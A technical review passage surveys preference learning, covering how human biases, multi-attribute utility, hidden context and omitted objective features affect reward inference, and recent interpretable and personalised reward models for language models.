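Researchers have also tried to make the behavioural model more accurate. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) made an early attempt in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, which models people with false beliefs and a kind of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

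In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts the temptation, so she takes a longer route to avoid it.

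Their program calculated the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, given the person's path. When someone chose doughnuts on two occasions out of three, the calculated probability that they preferred the café was 0.59. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. In an experiment with 120 people, those who already had evidence that the traveller liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

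A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than a guess, although it rises if the program assumes less noise. The program also measures what people want by the value of each meal before discounting, so the pull of the doughnuts is a bias by definition. Many people would agree that it is a bias, but the data did not establish this.

Knowing exactly how someone discounts future rewards may not be enough to advise them, as Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the whole plan is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. Once she has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

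The same discounting can therefore produce three kinds of behaviour. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person foresees that they would do the same, so they never buy it.

Suppose an AI system is given her type and plans for her with a constant discount rate, so that its advice doesn't change from one day to the next. Skalse and Abate proved that in almost any environment where tasks end, some other reward function would produce exactly her behaviour but call for different advice. The only exception in their theorem is when her discount for the first step matches the system's. Evans and colleagues probably avoided much of this ambiguity by allowing only a few numbers for each restaurant, which left fewer alternative explanations.

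### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can lead a system to act against a person's wishes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that attributed her behavior to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that she could write it again.

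They therefore tried to learn the planner, using a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and predicts the route. To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and made one of two further assumptions. In one version, they took the rewards for some tasks as known, trained the network on those tasks, and then searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in the others. In the other version, they knew none of the rewards, but assumed that the person was close to optimal and learned the planner and the rewards together.

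The demonstrators were simulated agents with biases such as overconfidence, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting. Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and its errors worsened the inferences more than learning the bias improved them. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

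That limitation came from the networks of 2019 and is not a theorem. Schwarzer and colleagues' 2025 method avoids it by not using a planner, though it still needs many correct labels.

A bias can help an observer infer what someone wants, if the observer understands the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a situation in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever the nearby rewards are, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which reward she prefers. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can learn her preference. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues also ran experiments with many biases from psychology, and found that wrong models of the bias could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models improved. The worst-case theorems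 do not guarantee this improvement, so the result is some evidence that better models of human psychology help in practice.

### Hard decisions reveal more

The rational person by the hole reveals little because her decision is too easy. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions that people make without knowing all the facts. In their setting, a preference is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake.

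A doctor must decide whether to treat patients for a disease. If missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy person, she should treat anyone whose chance of having the disease is above 20%, because at that point the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). An observer who sees her treat patients at 21% and send them home at 19% can infer that the ratio is about four. But if a very accurate test puts every patient at either 1% or 99%, she will treat only those at 99% under almost any trade-off. Her decisions would then fit a doctor who thinks a missed case is 99 times as bad as needless treatment, and also one who thinks needless treatment is 99 times as bad as a missed case.

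Laidlaw and Russell found that the more uncertain the decisions are, the fewer of them an observer needs to see to estimate the trade-off to a given precision. Uncertain decisions also let the observer identify the exact trade-off without assuming that the person decides optimally. This is counterintuitive, since missing information might be expected to make preferences harder to learn. The result covers separate decisions with two options and a single trade-off, so it may not extend to a life of connected choices like Ravi's. An observer also has to allow for doctors who misjudge the chances.

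### Treating other feedback as choice

People reveal what they want in many ways besides acting in front of an observer, such as correcting a robot's arm, giving the robot instructions or switching it off. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) presents reward-rational choice, a framework developed with Hong Jun Jeon and Anca Dragan that treats all of these as noisy choices from a set of options. The set is often implicit, because nobody shows the person a list.

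To use the framework, a designer specifies the options and a grounding function, which maps each option to something the robot could do. A version of the Boltzmann formula then assigns higher probability to options that lead to better robot behaviour. When a person compares two robot movements, the options are those movements. When she switches a robot off, her options are to switch it off or to do nothing, which would let the robot carry on.

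Suppose that a stopped robot is worth 0 and β is 1. Under the formula, she will switch the robot off about 95% of the time if carrying on is worth −3, and about 5% of the time if it is worth 3. The robot should therefore treat a press of the switch as about twenty times as probable if carrying on is worth −3 than if it is worth 3, and expect similar actions in future to be bad too.

A system can combine different kinds of feedback because each becomes evidence about the same reward function. In Milli's experiments, demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the system knew little, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine adjustments. The choice of feedback can also be informative, since a person who reaches for the off switch instead of correcting the robot probably thinks the danger is serious.

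The framework also has the weaknesses of the Boltzmann model, and adds the risk of misidentifying the person's options. If the person could not reach the switch, a system that assumes she could have pressed it will treat her inaction as approval. Skalse and Abate cite work from 2020 which found that errors about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic.

The thesis also examines people who don't choose rationally. One part uses an economic theory in which a person first picks a menu and later, under temptation, picks an item from it, like someone who decides in the supermarket whether to have biscuits in the house. Milli shows that an observer who sees only what such people consume, and ignores temptation, cannot recover what they wanted beforehand. The observer can recover it by asking them to compare menus, as long as they foresee their own temptation. For n items, this takes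 on the order of n² log n comparisons, or n log n if an approximate answer is enough.

Another part deals with Twitter, where people click, like and share for too many reasons to model each action as a rational choice. The method uses one rare but strong signal, the request not to see a post again, to learn how strongly the other actions indicate that a user values something. Milli and colleagues ran it on data from millions of users. Trusting this signal is a normative assumption, and a user who asks to hide an upsetting post may still think it was worth seeing.

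## How is a choice broken into features and weights?

Suppose a property website records which flats people choose, and its engineers assume the Bradley–Terry model. With enough choices, they can estimate how much better people find one flat than another. But the estimate doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the rent and how much from the journey to work. To separate the two, the engineers need a further assumption about how the parts of a preference combine.

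### When do the parts add up?

Most methods assume that the parts simply add up, as in the flat-hunter's weighted sum of brightness and travel time. In the general form, each feature of an option x first gets a score of its own:

$$v(x) = \lambda_1 v_1(x_1) + \lambda_2 v_2(x_2) + \dots + \lambda_n v_n(x_n)$$

For example, $v_1$ might map a flat's rent to a number from 0 for the worst on the market to 1 for the best. The weight $\lambda_1$ is then how much moving from the worst rent to the best adds to the flat's overall value.

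Multi-attribute utility theory deals with choices between options that have several features, and it specifies when a sum like this can represent someone's preferences. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) sets the theory out for practitioners. The main condition for using a sum is mutual preferential independence. When two options have the same level of some features, that level must not affect which option the person prefers. Someone who prefers a bright, expensive flat to a dark, cheap one when both are ten minutes from work must also prefer it when both are an hour away. The same must hold whichever features the two options share.

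*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) restates a theorem that goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu. With three or more features, an additive score exists if and only if the person's preferences meet this condition, provided the features vary finely enough for a change in one to offset a change in another.

With only two features, trade-offs must also satisfy the Thomsen condition. Suppose someone thinks a flat at 900 a month with a 20-minute commute is as good as one at 1,000 with 10 minutes, and that one at 1,000 with 30 minutes is as good as one at 1,100 with 20. The condition then requires them to think that 900 with 30 minutes is as good as 1,100 with 10. Gonzales gives an example in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* showing that independence doesn't guarantee the Thomsen condition when only two features vary finely enough.

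Preferences that violate independence are easy to find. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* gives the example of a gourmet who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish. If a meal's value is the sum of a score for the dish and a score for the wine, beef adds the same amount with either wine, so the first preference requires red to score higher than white. Likewise, the second requires white to score higher than red, so no weights can satisfy both.

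Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of features. Adding "the wine suits the dish" to the list makes a sum work again. This defence is fair when someone can revise the list, but a system with a fixed list can't add the feature it needs. And an analyst who may add a feature whenever the sum fails can make it fit almost any set of choices.

Even when an additive score exists, asking people about one feature at a time can produce the wrong one. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying her quality of health by the square root of the number of years and by a score for her spending. Her preferences meet the condition for an additive score, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. An analyst asks her which quality of health is halfway between 0.2 and 1, and she says 0.6. But the halfway point in the additive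 score is about 0.45, because she would give up 40 of 50 years to improve her health from 0.2 to 0.45, and the same 40 to improve it from 0.45 to 1. If the analyst adds up her answers, the formula can rank lives in the wrong order.

### Rent against travel time

Flat A costs 300 a month more than flat B but is 20 minutes closer to work. Suppose a renter's weights are −0.5 for each 100 of monthly rent and −0.1 for each minute of travel. Compared with flat B, flat A loses 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points on rent and gains 20 × 0.1 = 2 points on travel, so it scores 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that she chooses A is $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 62%. The ratio of the weights implies that saving a minute is worth 20 a month to her, so she would pay up to 400 a month more to save 20 minutes.

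An observer has to work backwards from her choices to her weights. Suppose that rent and travel time always move together in this city, so that every minute saved costs exactly 15 a month. If one flat saves her m minutes compared with another, the difference in score is

$$m \times (0.15\,w_{rent} - w_{travel})$$

where $w_{rent}$ is her weight on each 100 of rent and $w_{travel}$ is her weight on each minute. However many choices the observer sees, they reveal only that the expression in brackets equals 0.025. Many pairs of weights give that number, including all four in the table. They make different predictions only about a flat that breaks the pattern, such as flat C, which costs 300 more than B but saves just 10 minutes.

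| Possible flat-hunter | Weight per 100 of rent | Weight per minute | Chooses A over B | Chooses C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real one | −0.5 | −0.1 | 62% | 38% |
| Cares far more about both | −2.5 | −0.4 | 62% | 3% |
| Ignores rent | 0 | −0.025 | 62% | 56% |
| Likes high rent, ignores travel | 0.17 | 0 | 62% | 62% |

Features rarely move together this perfectly. When they nearly do, the observer can still identify the weights in principle, but needs many more choices to do so.

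Another solution is to ask about options that the market doesn't offer. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing between five offices. An analyst asks him how much the share of clients living near an office would have to rise to make up for 5 extra minutes of commuting, and the consultant says that a rise from 70% to 78% would be enough. After several such questions, the analyst can cancel out most of the differences between the offices, until one is at least as good as the others in every remaining respect. But the questions are hard to answer, and a long list of options would require many of them.

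### Asking which features mattered

People may find it easier to explain a choice they have just made. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested this with a game about picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has six features, such as colour and smell, and each feature has three possible values. A player chooses between two mushrooms. She can also answer feature queries, such as which of the two colours she prefers, and say in her own words which features mattered.

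The method treats any feature she doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. If she mentions only colour and smell, the program can exchange the other four features between the two mushrooms, in any combination, and assume her choice would stay the same. One answer can yield up to 15 extra training comparisons. The exchanges also break up correlations between features. If mushrooms with a good colour were always heavy, the new comparisons would include light mushrooms with a good colour.

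This inference is risky because people don't mention everything they care about. Someone comparing two flats whose rents differ by 5 a month probably won't mention rent. Peng and colleagues therefore swap only the values that the person saw. Swapping rents that differ by 5 does little harm, but if a program doubled one flat's rent and assumed she would make the same choice, it would wrongly learn that rent doesn't matter to her.

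The first simulations used perfect answers and varied whether one, three or all six features affected a mushroom's value. Combining feature queries with descriptions took the fewest comparisons to learn an accurate reward function, especially when only one feature mattered, and plain comparisons did worst. The combined method also beat plain comparisons in a flight-booking task with eight features and 20 reward functions, where GPT-4 turned real people's descriptions into lists of relevant features.

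Finally, 36 people played the mushroom game in three groups of 12, each with a different kind of query, and each person answered 30 queries. The combined method again learned best. Compared with people who only chose between mushrooms, those who also answered feature queries found the task harder and took longer. Those who gave descriptions as well showed no significant increase in difficulty or time, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

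A more serious limitation is that the players weren't expressing their own tastes. The researchers gave them a reward function, taught them to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from it and asked them to choose accordingly. The study therefore shows that people can report which features matter when they already know, but leaves open whether they know which features drive their own choices.

The game also defined tastiness as a sum. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences may not divide this way. For example, a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring separately about bounciness, colour or size.

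### Reward models with named concepts

A chatbot's answer doesn't come with a ready-made list of features. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, therefore built a concept bottleneck reward model, a network that must score an answer on named concepts before it can produce a reward. They chose ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, honesty and readability. One part of the network reads the request x and the answer y and estimates a score c for each concept. Another part reads only the request and sets the weights:

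$$r(x,y) = w_1(x)\,c_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{10}(x)\,c_{10}(x,y)$$

Because the weights depend on the request, verbosity can have a different weight in a bedtime story than in a weather report. This makes the model more flexible than a sum with fixed weights, but within each request it is still a weighted sum of the concepts.

To learn what the concepts mean, the network needs labels that show which of two answers is more honest, more readable and so on. Labelling all ten concepts for every pair is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which labels to collect. The first chose labels at random, and the second chose those the network was most uncertain about. The third combined that uncertainty with how much each concept affected the reward. The fourth chose the labels expected to most reduce uncertainty about the network's predictions.

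The experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from 17 language models, and was repeated five times. The fourth method learned the concepts fastest, followed by the third, while choosing by uncertainty alone made little difference. Better concept scores made the reward easier to inspect, but all four methods predicted the preferred answer about equally well.

GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so the experiment measured agreement with another language model. UltraFeedback doesn't rely on human preference labels either. The results show that a network can learn ten named concepts with few resources, but they don't show whether people's choices depend on those concepts.

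Correlated features are a problem here too. Laguna and colleagues also tried encoding the answers with language models that had probably been trained on UltraFeedback. The concepts were strongly correlated in those models' internal representations, and the concept labels didn't improve performance. If helpfulness and correctness always had the same score, weights of 2 and 0 would fit people's choices as well as weights of 1 and 1. Someone who inspected the first pair would wrongly conclude that correctness didn't matter to people.

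A named list also leaves out any concept its designers didn't think of. Some methods avoid this by finding components without naming them first, but they still can't use information the model never received.

### When the context is missing

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input. It could be the rater's income, the day of the week, or the instructions the rater followed.

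They proved that ordinary preference learning combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b)$$

where A is the set of options. The learned scores rank the options in exactly the same order as their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give any option any score.

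Suppose the property website learns one score for each flat from all its users, but doesn't record who owns a car. Flat A is out of town and has parking. Flat B is next to the station, and flat C is in the same building as B but darker. Car owners, who make up 60% of users, rank them A, B, C. Everyone else ranks them B, C, A.

| Flat | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
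| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The formula also counts each flat's tie with itself, which doesn't change the order. B gets the highest score because every user prefers it to C, its darker neighbour, even though 60% of users prefer A to B. If C left the market, A would come first. If the website recorded which users owned a car, it could learn a separate ranking for each group and recommend the right flat to each.

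Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it is better on average than leaving it out. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

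Hidden context does less harm if it adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option. Under mild conditions, the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They note that average utility isn't always a safe target, because a small group with extreme preferences can dominate it.

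To detect hidden context, they trained models to estimate a distribution of possible scores for each answer. A statistic called r² measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers, and the rest is attributed to hidden context. They tested this method on a dataset in which half the labels marked the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one. In one version of the model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. In a second version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

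A drop in r² is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the missing factor. No single value separates good data from bad, because 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from unmixed data in the other.

The distributions can also make a reward model safer. Jailbreaks are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, often by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. Using the low end of the second version's distributions as the score reduced this to 13%. This method was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

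### Optimising an incomplete list

A missing feature can do more damage once a system starts acting on what it has learned. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a system whose objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it to get more of something in its objective.

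In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective.

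Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3, diversity and well-being start at 6, and nothing can fall below zero. The total starts at 18. If the system raises the first two evenly at the expense of the others, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are zero, which leaves a total of 14.1.

Data from before the system was switched on may not reveal this. If engagement and well-being had always risen together, an objective that included only engagement would have predicted people's choices well until the system started to raise engagement in ways that lowered well-being.

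Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a stronger result, that optimisation can push utility below any given level. This requires that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. It also requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable.

Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this theorem doesn't show that optimisation will do harm in practice, because omitted attributes may not be able to fall that far. If all four attributes of the recommendation system had started at 3, for a total of 12, the final total of 14.1 would have been an improvement. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a worst possible level, even though optimisation can do harm in those cases too.

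Neth proposes instead that optimisation will eventually leave people worse off than they are now if some omitted feature is above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The system that started at 18 meets this condition, because with one attribute at zero the other three can add up to at most 17.3. Like the original theorems, though, the condition covers only where optimisation ends up and not how soon the harm begins.

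One remedy is to have the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. Another is to keep revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that utility keeps rising if people repeatedly choose the attributes where an extra unit of resources would do the most good. They assumed that some attributes still matter more than others, that the system wastes nothing and that it changes the world slowly enough for people to step in. In the example, the designers might replace revenue with well-being once revenue had overtaken it.

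Neth replies that this requires people to measure the attributes they left out because they were hard to measure. A more modest strategy is to stop whenever things start to get worse and then look for a better objective. Nobody has to measure each attribute, but people must be able to notice the decline and still be able to switch the system off.

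## What components do methods find in the feedback that trains language models?

Several recent methods look for components in people's comparisons instead of starting from a list of named concepts. They name the components afterwards, if at all.

Most of these methods start by having a language model turn a request and an answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that several of these studies build on, the list has 4,096 numbers. Subtracting the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's gives another list, z, which describes how the two answers differ. A simple reward model has a list of weights, w, with one weight for each number, and it predicts the choice correctly when the weighted sum w · z is above zero. The weights define a direction in the space of embeddings, and a component in this work is usually such a direction.

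### Directions in which answers differ

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) applies principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to about 550,000 comparisons. The technique finds the direction in which the differences between preferred and rejected responses vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction becomes a small reward model, called a head. To adapt to a new user, the method checks how well each head predicts a few of the user's choices and gives the better heads more weight.

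The first 100 heads of a small reward model were tested on sets of comparisons about particular qualities. One head agreed with 96% of the labels in the humour set, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Another did best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. After adapting to five choices for each quality, the method averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 71% for the ordinary model.

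However, 100 random directions reached 85% with the same adaptation. On this model, most of the gain came from having many directions to choose from, and less from choosing them well. On a larger model, the principal components scored 93%, the best random directions 88%, and the ordinary model 84%.

The heads' names are also tentative. If all 100 heads answered at random, the best would score about 64% on a test of 80 questions, so 96% isn't luck. But the "humour" head was also joint best at user-friendliness, and it may respond to something that both qualities share. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the heads one by one.

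Another problem is that principal components don't depend on which answers people chose. The analysis uses only the average of $zz^T$, which measures how the differences vary together. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z but leaves $zz^T$ unchanged, so the method would have found the same directions if everyone had picked the opposite answer every time. The method uses people's preferences only when it weights the heads.

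### Sparse features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "measurable preferences", the ways in which paired answers differ, from "expressed preferences", the differences that predict people's choices. If no pair contrasts a secular answer with a traditional one, the data can't reveal which kind people would prefer.

Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a set of features and rebuilds each embedding from only a few of them. They allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active in each pair of answers. The limit makes each feature more likely to stand for a single concept, because two answers usually differ in only a few respects.

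A language model then writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", from five pairs in which the feature is strong. To check the description, a second model uses it to judge which answer in each of 300 new pairs has more of the feature. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if its description predicts the feature's actual values. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

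They applied this to seven datasets. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Some preferences, such as a liking for direct answers, were similar in every dataset, but others reversed. For example, jokes helped an answer on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, but hurt it in two other datasets. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and the answer that beat the refusal often contained harmful material.

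Two further checks support the descriptions. In 5,000 comparisons where people explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive ones. Movva and colleagues also reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46% on a safety test, up from 9%, and did about as well as before on other tests. The comparisons selected using this feature had therefore been making the model unsafe.

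In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) put a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model. They trained it on 50 million passages of web text, so its features describe text in general rather than the differences between answers. They attached it halfway up a language model and used 80,000 comparisons to learn a weight for each feature. The reward is the weighted sum of the active features. Their largest model scored 73.6 on a standard test of reward models, higher than any other model they compared, so an interpretable design doesn't have to be less accurate.

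GPT-4o named the features based on passages that activated them. A feature it described as ethical considerations has a positive weight, and one for harmful advice has a negative weight. But the names can overstate what the features represent. One of the three passages printed for the ethical feature is only a chatbot's routine offer to answer more questions.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of a feature linked to safety. Rewards for safe answers to safety-related requests rose, while other rewards hardly changed. Changing a weight has no effect where the feature is inactive, so the feature must be active mainly in those safe answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the feature represents safety or something that usually accompanies it, such as the wording of a polite refusal.

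### Groups of experts

A mixture-of-experts reward model combines several small reward models, called experts. A router reads the request x and decides how much each expert's score of the answer y should count:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_k$ is the score from expert k and $\pi_k$ is its share of the weight. In principle, each expert could learn a different component of preference.

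In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training doesn't produce this division of labour. They trained five experts on Reddit comparisons from four broad categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The router gave the experts nearly equal weight, and they behaved much alike. Wang and colleagues then added penalties for spreading a request over many experts, leaving some experts unused, and correlation between the experts' judgements.

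With these penalties, the experts covered all four categories, although the model never saw the category labels. Of the requests routed most strongly to each expert, 85% came from its main category, up from 61%. Experts were also about 6 points more accurate in their own category than the average expert. But overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

On a larger mixed dataset, 20 experts specialised in areas such as competition mathematics, summaries and requests for help with harmful activities. Human raters found these specialisms more coherent than those of ordinary experts. The specialised experts were also easier to recombine for new preferences. Adjusting the router on 50 examples of a preference, such as one for humour, raised average accuracy by 26 points, compared with 10 for ordinary experts.

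Most of these components are kinds of request, though, and not things that people want. Knowing that an expert handles mathematics doesn't reveal whether it rewards correct answers, clear steps or neat formatting. The same team took this up in a second paper, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*. Their new method selects the comparisons in which an expert contributes most to the difference between the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$:

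$$c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\lvert r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\rvert$$

An expert with 90% of the weight contributes nothing to a comparison if it gives both answers the same score. A language model reads the ten comparisons to which an expert contributes most and describes what they have in common.

The team tested how well such descriptions predicted an expert's or feature's behaviour on new Reddit comparisons. The correlation was 0.42 for the new method, 0.34 for the earlier one based on routing, 0.23 for the method of Movva and colleagues and 0.16 for that of Zhang and colleagues. The team was comparing its own method with rival ones, and even a correlation of 0.42 leaves much of an expert's behaviour unexplained. The team acknowledges that the descriptions may be neither unique nor complete, and warns against treating the patterns as shared human values.

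### What people share and what is personal

These methods look for components in everyone's choices together. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also models individuals. All users share a small set of basic reward functions, and each user has their own non-negative weights on them, which add up to 1. For a new user, the system only needs to learn the weights.

LoRe was tested on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 chatbots, often about contentious subjects. With fewer than four training examples per person on average, it had a reported accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model for everyone. This seems to show that even a few choices reveal something about a person's individual preferences.

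Eldagla and colleagues built on LoRe in the study that split each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation. The full formula for user u is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

where e is the embedding, the columns of V are the shared directions, w̄ is the population term and δ is the deviation. Training penalises large values of both terms. Unlike LoRe, it allows negative weights, so one person can like what another dislikes along the same direction.

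They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a larger dataset from five countries. The 200 people they selected from Community Alignment had a median of 225 comparisons each, more than ten times as much data per person as in PRISM. An existing reward model correctly predicted 64% of the held-out choices in Community Alignment. The new method was about 3 percentage points more accurate, whether it used one direction or 20.

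When Eldagla and colleagues set every personal deviation to zero, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so the whole gain came from the shared part. Removing the penalty on deviations didn't help, and neither did restricting the analysis to people with at least 200 comparisons. For new users, the shared direction alone did at least as well as personal weights learned from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons.

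A result like this could mean that the method can't detect personal tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data in which they had planted some. In one test, they created 60 artificial users who liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and had them all judge the same pool of answers. In another, they divided PRISM users into two groups and altered the embeddings so that the groups had opposite tastes.

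| Data | Accuracy with one shared direction | Accuracy with each user's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial users | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with planted tastes | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM with nothing planted | 57% | 54% |

The method can therefore find strong personal tastes of this form, even with as little data per person as PRISM has, but it might miss weaker ones. It correctly matched only about half of the artificial users to their true tastes.

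Eldagla and colleagues also reported an error in the code released with LoRe, which formatted the chosen answer as ordinary text but the rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. They measured an accuracy of about 98% with the error and about 59% without it, which was no better than the existing reward model. The LoRe team told them privately that the error had affected the published results, but it is unclear why the published figure for PRISM was 71% rather than 98%.

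People may still want different things from chatbots. Eldagla and colleagues tested only one reward model's embeddings, and a model trained to predict what people generally prefer may discard the details on which individuals differ. The method also assumes that a personal taste is a fixed direction in the embeddings, so it could miss the preferences of someone who wants short answers at work and long ones at home.

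Movva and colleagues did find a personal difference in Community Alignment. Most people preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's weight for this feature from 16 of their conversations improved a standard measure of prediction by about 1%. This small gain suggests that a method can detect some personal tastes by estimating the weight of one well-chosen feature instead of many weights at once.

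### Why another analysis may find different components

As in the earlier example of brevity and formality, an analyst can replace the shared directions in V with mixtures of them and adjust everyone's weights to match, without changing any prediction. For any invertible matrix R,

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w) = Vw$$

Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable R can make a single direction look as similar to a named concept as the analyst likes. They therefore interpret only the products, such as Vw̄, which do not depend on the choice of R.

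Principal component analysis avoids this ambiguity by requiring the directions to be at right angles and ranking them by how much the data vary along each. The result is unique but not necessarily meaningful. For example, if brevity and formality vary equally and brief answers are even slightly more formal, the first component will be brevity plus formality and the second will be brevity minus formality, although people may think of brevity and formality as separate qualities.

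LoRe also narrows the choice by not allowing negative weights, but this makes opposite tastes harder to represent. On the artificial users, LoRe did no better than chance with one direction and needed two to reach the 89% that Eldagla and colleagues' method reached with one.

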